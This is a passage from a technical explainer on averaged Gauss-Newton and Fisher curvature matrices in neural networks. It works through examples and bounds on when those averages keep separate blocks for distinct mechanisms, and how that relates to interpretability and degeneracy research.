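# When averaged Gauss-Newton matrices keep or lose the block structure of separate mechanisms

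## Per-input curvature, its average and what a block means

The Gauss-Newton matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. It has one row and one column for each parameter and is named after an old method for fitting curves to data by least squares. Machine-learning researchers now compute it, or the closely related Fisher information matrix, mostly for neural networks. They use it to choose training steps, estimate uncertainty, prune weights and trace predictions back to training examples.

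Researchers usually average the curvature matrix over many inputs. But a network that answers questions about chemistry and football may well use some of its parameters for chemistry and others for football. Each input's own curvature matrix then involves only the parameters used on that input. The average over all inputs may or may not still separate into a chemistry part and a football part, depending on the algebra.

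### Curvature on one input

Let θ be the vector of a network's D parameters and f(x, θ) the network's C outputs on an input x. In a regression model, the outputs are the predictions. In a classifier, they are logits, raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A loss function compares the outputs with the correct answer, the label y.

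Two sets of derivatives go into the matrix. The Jacobian J(x) has C rows and D columns and holds the derivative of every output by every parameter, so a small step δ in the parameters moves the outputs by about J(x)δ. The output Hessian H(x) is the C-by-C matrix of second derivatives of the loss by the outputs. The per-input term is

G(x) = J(x)ᵀ H(x) J(x),

and the averaged matrix Ḡ is the mean of G(x) over a data distribution. Some authors add the terms up instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale.

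H(x) has a simple form for the two most common losses, and Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) derive both in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. With squared loss, ½‖f − y‖², H(x) is the identity matrix. With cross-entropy on softmax probabilities p (minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class), it is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Neither matrix depends on the label y, so computing G(x) doesn't require the label.

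Both matrices are positive semidefinite, meaning that no direction has negative curvature. This is obvious for the identity. For softmax, it holds because diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a random draw from the classes, and variances can't be negative. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses this covariance fact in its proofs. G(x) is also positive semidefinite, because δᵀG(x)δ is the quadratic form of H(x) at the output step J(x)δ. Curvature along a single direction therefore can't cancel between inputs in the average. If vᵀḠv = 0 for a direction v, then vᵀG(x)v = 0 on every input in the average, since a mean of non-negative numbers is zero only when all of them are.

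### What the quadratic form measures

The number δᵀG(x)δ has a concrete meaning, and for softmax a few lines are enough to get to it. Suppose a parameter step δ shifts the logits by ε. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the old predictions and the new ones works out to

log(Σᵢ pᵢ exp(εᵢ)) − Σᵢ pᵢεᵢ.

For small ε, the first-order terms of this divergence cancel, leaving half the variance of the shifts εᵢ under the network's own probabilities, or ½ εᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)ε. Substituting J(x)δ for ε gives a divergence of ½ δᵀG(x)δ, with an error that shrinks like the cube of the step. Squared loss gives the same result if we read the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance, because the divergence is then ½‖ε‖².

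So the quadratic form measures change in behaviour. Because it can be read as a variance, it is zero when the same number is added to every logit, as it should be, since such a shift changes no probability.

A mechanism is a part of the parameters, or a set of directions in parameter space, that affects the output on some inputs and not on others. It is active on an input if changing it changes the output there to first order. For a classifier, "output" means the probabilities. A direction v is active on x exactly when vᵀG(x)v > 0. Two mechanisms are co-active if both are active on the same input.

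Activity in this sense is local. A neuron switched off by its activation function on some input has no first-order effect there, even if a large change to its weights would switch it on. Activity is also binary, so it doesn't measure how much curvature a mechanism contributes. With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, a change Δ in the difference between the logits contributes p(1 − p)Δ² to the quadratic form. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. A mechanism that a classifier uses only on inputs where it is very confident can therefore be active on all of them and still add very little to Ḡ.

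### Fisher matrices and the full Hessian

The Fisher matrix is defined differently, using the gradient of a label's log-probability with respect to the parameters, where the label is drawn at random from the network's own predicted distribution for an input. The matrix is the mean, over labels and inputs, of this gradient's outer product with itself. For a classifier, the mean over labels is a finite sum with one term per class, weighted by that class's probability, so it needs no sampling. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also rewrites that sum as four times the sum of the outer products of the derivatives of √p, where p is a class's predicted probability. The Fisher matrix therefore measures ordinary squared distance between the square roots of the probabilities.

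For squared loss and softmax cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Fisher matrix can be written as the expected second derivative of the negative log-probability, which the chain rule splits into JᵀHJ and a remainder proportional to the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the outputs. That gradient averages to zero over labels drawn from the model, and H does not depend on the label, so only JᵀHJ, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is left. More generally, the two matrices are equal whenever the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, which includes the Gaussian and softmax cases. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) state this condition in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* and credit it to James Martens.

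The empirical Fisher matrix is defined like the Fisher matrix, except that it uses the label from the dataset instead of one drawn from the model. As Kunstner and colleagues stress, it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the dataset's labels do not come from the model's distribution. (Statisticians also often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher.) With a single output and squared loss, each input contributes r²JᵀJ, where r is the residual, the gap between prediction and label. As the network learns to fit its data, the residuals shrink and the whole matrix goes to zero, while the true Fisher matrix approaches the full Hessian of the loss.

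The empirical Fisher matrix agrees with the true one in the limit if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and has seen enough data for its capacity. The empirical version is often defended on the grounds that the two agree once the model fits well, but high accuracy doesn't show that these conditions hold. In a logistic-regression demonstration by Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical matrix was a good match in a case where the classifier reached 73% accuracy, and a bad one in cases where it reached 85% or more but rested on false assumptions about the data. Martens's *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also rates the empirical version considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. It is a particular problem for anyone looking for mechanisms, because weighting by r² means that a mechanism contributes less to the matrix when the network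 does well on the relevant inputs. Drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix for the same amount of computation, so the usual argument that the empirical version saves computation is weak.

The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves something out too. The full Hessian of the loss on one input is

G(x) + Σₘ (∂loss/∂fₘ) ∇²fₘ,

where ∇²fₘ holds the second derivatives of output m by the parameters. The sum is the part of the curvature that comes from the network's outputs being curved functions of the parameters, and its weights are the slopes of the loss: f − y for squared loss, and p minus the one-hot label (a 1 for the correct class, 0 elsewhere) for cross-entropy. When the data are perfectly fitted these slopes are zero and nothing is missing. Dangel and colleagues give a small example with the Rosenbrock function, (1 − s)² + α(t − s²)², a standard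 test problem for optimisers. Its Hessian and its Gauss-Newton matrix by s and t differ in a single entry, by 4α(s² − t), which vanishes along the curve t = s² where the second residual is zero. Away from a perfect fit the full Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions. The Gauss-Newton matrix cannot, and the argument above about directions that are flat in the average depends on that.

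### How few directions one input involves

Each per-input term is a very large matrix, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which it has any curvature, is at most the rank of H(x), which is at most the number of outputs C. Softmax lowers this bound to C − 1 because the probabilities must sum to 1. *Deep Learning and Geometric Deep Learning* (2023) gives a short proof. The gradients of the log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities, add up to the gradient of the constant 1, which is zero, so at most C − 1 of them are independent. For MNIST, a standard set of images of the ten digits, the rank on one image is therefore at most 9, while the matrix typically has more than 10,000 rows. The same correction appears in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021), whose rank formulas, with the number of classes K replaced by K − 1, matched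 the ranks measured in small networks on MNIST and two other image datasets.

Averaging can raise the rank of the matrix. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so, as *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) notes, an average over N inputs has rank at most N times that of H. A thousand MNIST images could give a matrix of rank 9,000. Each image has curvature in only nine directions, and Ḡ does not show which nine came from which image.

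### A model with two parameters

The smallest model in which anything interesting happens has one output and two parameters:

f = a·x₁ + b·x₂,

with squared loss ½(f − y)² and inputs x₁ and x₂ that are each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Parameter a is one mechanism and parameter b another. The Jacobian is the row (x₁, x₂) and H is the number 1, so G(x) is the outer product of the input with itself. Dangel and colleagues derive the same form for linear regression with any number of inputs and outputs. Since f is linear in a and b it has no second derivatives by them, and G(x) is the full Hessian. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, the possible inputs give:

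| Input (x₁, x₂) | G(x), rows and columns in the order a, b | Active |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), only x₁ on | [1 0; 0 0] | a |
| (0, 1), only x₂ on | [0 0; 0 1] | b |
| (1, 1), both on | [1 1; 1 1] | a and b |
| (0, 0), both off | [0 0; 0 0] | neither |

When only x₁ is on, b doesn't affect the output, so its row and column in the matrix are zero. When both inputs are on, the matrix has off-diagonal entries because the output depends on the sum a + b. Raising both parameters by a small amount h changes the output by 2h, while raising a by h and lowering b by h leaves it unchanged. The matrix for these inputs has two eigenvectors (directions that a matrix only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue): (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 0. Neither eigenvector is a mechanism of the model, because each mixes a and b in equal parts. The average matrix depends on how often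 each kind of input occurs.

### Why look for mechanisms in parameter space

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, what algorithm the network runs. Researchers usually begin with activations, the numbers that neurons produce. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to unrelated inputs, and raw weights are poor units too. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difficulty to degeneracy, which means that many different parameter settings give the same function. For example, two of the weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so the individual entries of either one mean little.

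Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind that paper, later argued for treating a mechanism as a vector in the space of all the network's parameters. Its example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights used to retrieve this fact could be spread over many neurons in several layers, so a method that analyses activations layer by layer would find the mechanism in pieces. A vector in parameter space can cover all the layers, and can also describe a mechanism that acts on several dimensions of an activation together. The proposal assumes that the network may need only a small subset of its mechanisms on any given input, and methods for decomposing a network's parameters into parts are based on this assumption.

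Averaged curvature fits this programme temptingly well. To find out which parameter changes matter, Bushnaq and colleagues define a "behavioral loss": the mean squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. At the original parameters every residual is zero by construction, so the term that Gauss-Newton normally omits vanishes, and the Hessian of the behavioural loss is 2Ḡ, with Ḡ the averaged matrix for squared loss. They suggest that for a language model the Kullback-Leibler divergence may suit better, and with that choice the Hessian is the Fisher matrix. Its zero eigenvalues mark directions in which the parameters can move, at least to second order, with no effect on what the network does over the dataset. (To second order only: the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, yet w is not free to move.)

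The averaged matrix Ḡ covers all layers together and separates directions that matter from those that do not, without labels or a prior guess about what the mechanisms are. Its eigenvectors are orthogonal vectors in parameter space, ranked by how much they affect the output. The degeneracy argument does not show that these eigenvectors are the mechanisms, or even that mechanisms used on different inputs will appear as separate blocks. Because the curvature of Ḡ along any direction is an average of non-negative terms, a zero eigenvalue means that the curvature along its eigenvector is zero on every input, but a non-zero eigenvalue does not show which inputs it came from.

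### Two meanings of "block"

Part of the difficulty is that people use "block structure" for two different properties.

The more familiar meaning of block structure is a pattern of zeros in given coordinates. A matrix is block-diagonal in a stated basis if the coordinates can be grouped so that every entry between different groups is zero. For a network, the coordinates are usually the weights as the software stores them, and the groups are often the layers. Dangel and colleagues draw the Gauss-Newton matrix of a small three-layer network as a six-by-six grid, with a row and a column for each layer's weights and each layer's biases. Any network's matrix can be divided this way, whether or not any of the blocks are zero. Methods such as K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, an approximation to the Fisher matrix that takes less computation) keep only the diagonal blocks. They set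 the entries between layers to zero regardless of their values in the full matrix.

Whether these zeros appear depends on the choice of coordinates. Writing the two-parameter model in terms of u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 rotates and flips the axes without changing the model's behaviour. The only-x₁ term becomes [½ ½; ½ ½] and the only-x₂ term becomes [½ −½; −½ ½], so two matrices that were diagonal are now full. The both-on term, which was full, becomes [2 0; 0 0]. In these coordinates, inputs that use one mechanism involve both parameters, while inputs that use both mechanisms involve only u.

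A stricter property, common block structure, survives such a rotation. The per-input terms have a common block structure if parameter space can be divided into orthogonal subspaces so that every term is block-diagonal in the same basis, which may be any rotation of the original one. The data with only x₁ or only x₂ on have this property in either set of coordinates. In u and v the two subspaces lie along the diagonals, and one rotation back to a and b makes the off-diagonal entries of both terms zero. If all the terms share a block structure, Ḡ has it too, because the off-diagonal blocks are zero in every term and so average to zero.

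The reverse does not follow. By the spectral theorem, any symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors and is diagonal in the basis they form, with every block of size one. Ḡ is symmetric, so some rotation always diagonalises it, whatever mechanisms the network has. A researcher who diagonalises Ḡ and finds orthogonal directions has therefore not yet learned anything about the network. To find out whether those directions divide the network's work, the researcher has to check whether the same rotation also makes the individual terms block-diagonal.

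Suppose the data for the two-parameter model include inputs with only x₁ on and inputs with both x₁ and x₂ on. The only-x₁ term has distinct eigenvalues, 1 and 0, so it is diagonal only in the original axes, a and b. In those axes, the both-on term has off-diagonal entries of 1. No rotation therefore diagonalizes both terms, and the only block structure they share is the trivial one, in which the whole space is a single block. The average over the same data, Ḡ, still has two orthogonal eigenvectors.

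## When the average stays block-diagonal

Suppose a network's parameters fall into two groups, A and B, with no parameter in both. The averaged matrix may still not be block-diagonal, because the entries between the groups depend on how the parameters affect the outputs, and a parameter in A can have the same effect as one in B.

### The block between two groups

Put the Jacobian's columns for A next to those for B, so that J(x) = [J_A(x) J_B(x)]. Multiplying out J(x)ᵀH(x)J(x) gives one diagonal block for each group and, between them, J_AᵀHJ_B and its transpose. Averaging works entry by entry, so the off-diagonal block of Ḡ is

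Ḡ_AB = E[J_A(x)ᵀ H(x) J_B(x)],

where E is the mean over the data. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give this formula for groups that are whole layers, and interpret it as a measure of how similarly the two groups move the outputs.

In the model f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the term for an input with both x₁ and x₂ on has an off-diagonal entry of 1. The parameters a and b are stored separately, but raising either by the same amount changes the output for this input equally. Dividing the off-diagonal entry by the square root of the product of the two diagonal entries makes couplings of different sizes comparable. This relative coupling lies between −1 and 1, and here it is 1.

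Off-diagonal entries can be negative, so they can cancel when averaged over inputs, unlike the curvature along a single direction. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) draws the same distinction for curvature with respect to the activations of different layers. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the whole Gauss-Newton matrix is positive semidefinite, but its off-diagonal blocks need not be.

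### Three ways to get a zero

The block is certain to be zero if A and B are never co-active. H is positive semidefinite, so it has a square root, a symmetric matrix H^½ whose square is H, and the curvature along a direction u in A is the squared length of H^½J_A u. If A is inactive on an input, this length is zero for every u. Then H^½J_A is zero, and so is J_AᵀHJ_B, which equals (H^½J_A)ᵀ(H^½J_B). If at least one group is inactive on each input, every term in the average is zero, and changing how often the inputs occur makes no difference. A network's chemistry and football parameters stay apart in this way as long as no question involves both. (A question about the glue in football boots might.)

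The block between co-active groups A and B is also zero if their effects on the outputs are orthogonal under H, meaning that J_AᵀHJ_B = 0 on each input. With squared loss, this happens when any step in A and any step in B move the outputs in perpendicular directions. Each input's term is again zero, so the weighting of the data doesn't matter.

The other possibility is that the terms are nonzero but the positive and negative ones cancel. *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) works through a model that multiplies one parameter by 1, another by the input x and a third by cos(x). With squared loss, the curvature entries are the average products of these features. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the entry between the parameters of 1 and x is zero because x averages to zero, even though both parameters are active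 on almost every input. If x is instead restricted to between 0 and 1, their relative coupling is 0.87.

Two of the three ways give every per-input term the same block structure, while the third, cancellation, gives zeros only in the average. Cancellation can also occur beyond tiny models. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), which studies near-block-diagonal Hessians, reports a case in which the off-diagonal signals cancel only once the matrices are large.

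### Rates, and separate outputs

Now let x₁ be on for 10% of the inputs to the two-parameter model and x₂ for 5%, independently, so that both are on for 0.5%. The averaged matrix is

Ḡ = [0.10 0.005; 0.005 0.05],

and the relative coupling is 0.005/√(0.10 × 0.05), or about 0.07. The both-on inputs have the largest possible coupling, but there are few of them. Ḡ is nearly block-diagonal without being exactly so, and no amount of extra data from the same distribution will make the 0.005 go away.

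Giving each mechanism its own output can remove the coupling. Suppose the first output is a·x₁ and the second is b·x₂. With squared loss, H is the identity and each parameter affects only its own output, so the coupling between a and b is zero even on inputs where both mechanisms are on.

The average stays block-diagonal here only if no parameter feeds both outputs, and having separate outputs doesn't guarantee that. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) trains a network with squared loss to return x² and y² from x and y, where y is zero 99% of the time. If this network were split into two subnetworks with no connections between them, the off-diagonal block would be zero on every input, including the 1% where y is nonzero. In the fully connected version, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, hidden neurons connect to both outputs, so nothing forces the block to be zero.

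Softmax restores the coupling even in the two-parameter model. Let the two outputs be logits, and let π₁ and π₂ be the softmax probabilities of their classes. The off-diagonal entry of H is −π₁π₂, which is also the Gauss-Newton entry between a and b on a both-on input. With two classes, H is π₁π₂[1 −1; −1 1], so the relative coupling on that input is −1 for any probabilities. Raising one logit by a small amount changes the probabilities in the same way as lowering the other by that amount. If the probabilities are near one half on every input, the relative coupling in Ḡ is about −0.07, the same size as with a single shared output.

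More classes can weaken the effect. With C equally likely classes, the relative coupling on a both-on input is −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes. Hong and colleagues cite a related proof that, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, the off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows. But a large vocabulary doesn't weaken the coupling between two words that share most of the probability on an input. If each has probability 0.45, the relative coupling between their logits is −0.82, however many other words there are.

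Hong and colleagues also recount an older argument that cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, makes the Hessian more nearly block-diagonal during training. The entries between hidden units contain factors of the form π(1 − π), which go to zero as the classifier grows confident. In the two-class example, however, the same factor also multiplies the diagonal, so the whole term shrinks and its relative coupling stays at −1. The relative coupling in the average weakens only if the network is more confident on the co-active inputs than on the others.

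### A bound from co-active inputs

The figure of 0.07 is an instance of a general bound. Take a direction u in A and a direction v in B. The coupling between them, uᵀḠ_AB v, is the mean over inputs of the dot product of H^½J_A u and H^½J_B v. Inputs on which A or B is inactive contribute zero. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the rest, gives

|uᵀḠ_AB v| ≤ √(K_A K_B),

where K_A is the part of the average curvature along u that comes from co-active inputs, and K_B is the same for v. Dividing both sides by the square root of the product of the total curvatures along u and v turns this into a bound on the relative coupling:

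|relative coupling| ≤ √(s_A s_B),

where s_A is the share of u's curvature that comes from co-active inputs, and s_B the share of v's.

In the example, both-on inputs contribute 0.005 of a's 0.10 (5%) and 0.005 of b's 0.05 (10%). The bound from these shares is √(0.05 × 0.10), again about 0.07. The coupling reaches the bound because every both-on term is the same. Orthogonality or cancellation can make the coupling smaller, but it can't exceed the bound.

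If two mechanisms are active independently, at rates q_A and q_B, and neither contributes more curvature when the other is active, then s_A = q_B and s_B = q_A, so the relative coupling is at most √(q_A q_B). This bound is 0.01 when each mechanism is active on 1% of inputs, but 0.9, which is almost uninformative, when each is active on 90%. Sparse activation is thus a good reason to expect Ḡ to be nearly block-diagonal, provided the mechanisms also fire independently. If x₂ were on only when x₁ is, with the same rates of 5% and 10%, the relative coupling would be 0.05/√(0.10 × 0.05), or 0.71. Even two mechanisms that are each active on only one input in a million can have a relative coupling of 1 if they are always active on the same inputs.

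The bound depends on curvature, which can be unevenly spread. If the original rates are kept but both inputs have the value 3 instead of 1 when they are on together, those cases, 0.5% of the total, contribute nine times as much curvature, and the relative coupling rises from 0.07 to 0.40.

The bound also covers only one pair of mechanisms. Suppose a thousand mechanisms of the same kind as a and b share one output and squared loss, and each is active independently on 1% of inputs. Every pair has a relative coupling of only 0.01, but all the couplings are positive, so they add up. The largest eigenvalue of Ḡ is about eleven times each of the others, and its eigenvector is an equal mixture of all thousand mechanisms. If the inputs took positive and negative values equally often, the couplings would average to zero and this eigenvector's eigenvalue would be no larger than the others, even though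 the mechanisms would be active together just as often.

### What the average keeps and what it can invent

Averaging preserves exactly which directions all the per-input terms send to zero. Each term is positive semidefinite, so its curvature along a direction is never negative and cannot cancel another term's. A direction with zero curvature in Ḡ therefore has zero curvature on every input, and each term sends that direction to zero because its square root does. It follows that the null space of Ḡ, the set of vectors it sends to zero, is the intersection of the terms' null spaces. *Procrustes Analysis with Deformations* (2022) proves this for any sum of positive semidefinite matrices.

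This also determines the range of Ḡ, the set of vectors it can produce. The range of a symmetric matrix is everything orthogonal to its null space, so the range of Ḡ is the span of all the terms' ranges together. *Sequential realization of Quantum Instruments* (2025) states the same fact for sums of two positive operators in quantum theory. With one output and squared loss, the rank of Ḡ is therefore the number of linearly independent gradients in the data. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* traces linear dependence among these gradients to networks that discard the information distinguishing one training input from another, especially early on or through ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs.

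The average is therefore enough for finding flat directions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) takes them from the null space of JᵀJ, for a behavioural loss. The method doesn't need to store the matrix, because multiplying it by a vector takes only one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product. However, the guarantee covers only exact zeros. A direction with an average curvature of 0.001 may have a curvature of 1 on one input in a thousand, and the network may depend on it there.

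The null space and range don't determine how the used part of parameter space divides into mechanisms, and averaging can create block structure that no single input's matrix has. Suppose the gradient with respect to parameters a and b is (1, 1) on half the inputs and (1, −1) on the other half, as in the two-parameter model when x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is 1 or −1. With squared loss, the terms are [1 1; 1 1] and [1 −1; −1 1], and their average, Ḡ, is the identity matrix. The parameters a and b therefore look separate in Ḡ, but they are co-active on every input, with a relative coupling of 1 or −1.

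Reweighting the data can reveal this cancellation. If the first kind of input is three times as common as the second, the off-diagonal entry becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while the diagonal entries stay at 1. A block that comes from separate activation or orthogonal effects would survive the reweighting. Reweighting can refute a proposed block but can't easily confirm one, because the terms may also cancel under the new weights. Averaging the squared size of J_AᵀHJ_B avoids the problem, since squares cannot cancel. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses a root mean square to measure interactions between features of adjacent layers, because a plain sum would let positive and negative influences cancel.

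This example has two separate mechanisms, but they lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each is active on half of the inputs. Something similar can happen with neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that a network can be modular even if its neurons have mixed roles, because the modules may be rotated away from the neuron axes. It uses ablation, removing a candidate module to see which functions fail, to tell real modules from statistical artefacts.

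If three gradients in a plane have equal length and equal weight and lie at 120 degrees to one another, their outer products average to a multiple of the identity, yet no rotation makes all three outer products diagonal. Mechanisms in non-orthogonal directions can therefore produce an average with as much apparent block structure as a matrix can have.

### How ReLU gating keeps neurons apart

In ordinary networks, ReLU neurons can make per-input terms exactly zero. A ReLU neuron computes h = max(0, w·x), where w is its vector of incoming weights, and passes h on through its outgoing weights. If w·x is negative, h is zero and stays zero under a small change to w. Changing an outgoing weight also has no effect, because that weight multiplies h. All the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore have zero gradients on this input, and their rows and columns in G(x) are zero.

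One example is the network f = v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x), where x is a single number, v₁ = v₂ = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. It computes the absolute value of x, using one neuron for positive numbers and the other for negative ones. The two neurons are never active on the same input, so under any distribution of inputs, Ḡ has one block for w₁ and v₁ and another for w₂ and v₂. With squared loss, each block has one flat direction, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output.

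Gating reduces the coupling between two neurons only to the extent that they fire on different inputs. If two neurons in the same layer each fire independently on half the inputs, both are active on a quarter of them, and with evenly spread curvature the bound on their relative coupling is 0.5. In most layers, ReLU gating probably weakens the coupling between neurons without removing it.

### Are modular networks more degenerate?

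Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if separate mechanisms made a network more degenerate, there would be reason to expect training to produce them. They use singular learning theory, a theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of parameter settings with a loss below ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. Twice this coefficient is an effective parameter count. If the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, the count is the number of quadratic directions. A direction with loss w⁴ counts as half a parameter. The theory predicts that learning favours solutions with low counts.

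Bushnaq and colleagues identify three internal sources of degeneracy:

- The activations of a layer may be linearly dependent over the data. Each such relation frees one direction for every neuron in the next layer, because that neuron's weights can change along the relation without altering its input.
- The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent. This gives zero eigenvalues as well, but the directions may be flat only to second order.
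- ReLU neurons may be synchronised, which means that they fire on exactly the same inputs. A set of k synchronised neurons acts on the data like a linear layer, and part of its incoming weight matrix can be traded against the outgoing one in k² ways, if the incoming matrix has full rank. Ten neurons with ten different firing patterns have 10 such freedoms, the rescaling of each neuron, and ten synchronised neurons have 100.

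The last source works against the separation that gating provides. Changing w₂ from −1 to 1 in the absolute-value network makes both neurons fire on positive numbers. The rank of Ḡ falls from 2 to 1 and the number of flat directions rises from two to three, but the separate blocks merge into one. (The comparison is imperfect because the new network computes a different function.) CallumMcDougall and colleagues had already noticed that, in general, features that depend on different, independent parts of the input are orthogonal and leave no zero eigenvalues among themselves, while features that depend on the same parts are more likely to be linearly dependent.

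This is inevitable to second order. Suppose the diagonal block for A has a flat direction u. The quadratic form of Ḡ is then zero at u, and because Ḡ is positive semidefinite, it sends u to zero, whatever the coupling between A and B. Coupling therefore cannot remove a flat direction from a group, but it can add one, as when the identity matrix becomes [1 1; 1 1]. For given diagonal blocks, the block-diagonal matrix has the fewest possible zero eigenvalues.

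The case for modularity has to rest on how the loss behaves beyond second order. Bushnaq and colleagues ask whether a network can use its free directions together. With the loss w₁²w₂², changing either w₁ or w₂ alone from the origin doesn't raise the loss, but changing both does. The points of zero loss therefore form a cross, and the effective parameter count is 1, whereas it would be 0 if they formed a plane. The Hessian at the origin is zero in both cases, so averaged curvature can't be used to tell whether free directions interfere.

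The modular network has two modules that read different parts of the input and write to different outputs. Moving along a free direction inside one module changes neither its outputs nor the other module, so the free directions of the two modules add up. If the second module also reads some variables inside the first, only directions that preserve those variables are guaranteed not to interfere. Each variable it reads adds a constraint, so reading fewer variables leaves more usable free directions. A network without modules can be treated as one big module and may also have many free directions, but according to the argument, nothing guarantees that they can be used together.

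Both modules in this argument can be active on every input. With squared loss, their off-diagonal block is zero because they write to separate outputs, not because they are active on different inputs. With softmax, the curvature couples them again, though the free directions inside each module still don't interfere. A network could therefore be modular in the sense of Bushnaq and colleagues even if Ḡ has no block structure.

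They acknowledge that they hold the parameters connecting the modules fixed, and that changing these could add free directions the argument doesn't count. They also acknowledge that most low-loss solutions might be non-modular, or that the modular ones might have higher counts for some other reason. In a comment on johnswentworth's *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Charlie Steiner questioned the intuition using an example from biology. He suggested that body plans evolved modules so that small mutations could make big changes, such as a whole extra body segment, rather than to hide degrees of freedom. LOGML's project proposal *Symmetry, degeneracy and effective dimensions of neural networks* still lists the link between learning coefficients and modularity among the questions to investigate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracks degeneracy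 by estimating the local learning coefficient throughout a transformer's training, but this alone doesn't compare modular solutions with non-modular ones.

The argument also leads to a way of searching for modules. If two modules interact through a connection of strength w, and changes in loss below ε don't matter, the number of freedoms that the connection removes is proportional to

1 − 2 log w / log ε.

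This is 1 for w = 1 and falls to zero at w = √ε. The proposed metric sums the logarithms of w/√ε over all connections between modules, and the best partition of the network has the smallest sum. With ε at one millionth, two connections of strength 0.01 count the same as one of strength 0.1. Squared strengths are closer to what a curvature matrix records, and by that measure the single connection counts 50 times as much as the two weaker ones combined. The derivation assumes that the connections act as independent constraints of similar importance, and the formula is proposed only as a starting guess.

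In the companion study, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues tried a version of the metric on four networks. They rotated each layer's activations into a basis meant to make interactions sparse, took the logarithms of the interaction strengths, and applied a standard clustering algorithm that searches for groups with more connections within them than between them. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the clusters matched the separate Fourier frequencies that the network uses for the task, although they call the graph they show cherry-picked. The study reports no modules in the language models Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. Compared with a principal-component basis, interactions were only slightly sparser in Tinystories-1M and no sparser in GPT2-small.

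Language models may still have separate mechanisms, even though the method failed on them. The method allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, and one author's best guess is that language models use more features than that, with few active at a time. The success on modular addition doesn't show that degeneracy produced the clusters, because the experiment did not compare the effective parameter counts of modular and non-modular networks that do the task equally well.

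## When mechanisms share parameters

A weight that helps a network recall a fact about chemistry may also help it recall one about football. If it does, the mechanisms for recalling the two facts have overlapping directions in parameter space, and Ḡ has no separate blocks for them even if no question involves both subjects.

### Gradients as sums of directions

Take a network with one output and squared loss, so that J(x) is a single gradient, g(x), and G(x) = g(x)g(x)ᵀ. Suppose that each of K mechanisms has a fixed direction v_k in parameter space, and that every input's gradient is a weighted sum of these directions:

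g(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + … + a_K(x)v_K = V a(x).

The matrix V has the directions as its columns, and the vector a(x) holds the coefficients, which depend on the input. An input uses mechanism k if a_k(x) is not zero. Each per-input term is V a(x)a(x)ᵀVᵀ, and V is the same for all of them, so

Ḡ = V E[aaᵀ] Vᵀ.

(With several outputs, the coefficients form a matrix A(x) with one column per output, and E[AHAᵀ] replaces E[aaᵀ].)

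If no input uses two mechanisms, E[aaᵀ] is diagonal, but Ḡ need not have a block for each mechanism. This is consistent with the earlier result that two mechanisms have a zero block between them if they are never co-active, because a mechanism can be active on an input that doesn't use it. If an input uses only v₁, a small step along v₂ still changes the output, in proportion to the dot product v₁·v₂.

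Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal whenever their eigenvalues differ. If the v_k are not orthogonal, a set of orthogonal eigenvectors cannot match all of them, however much data goes into the average.

### Two directions 60 degrees apart

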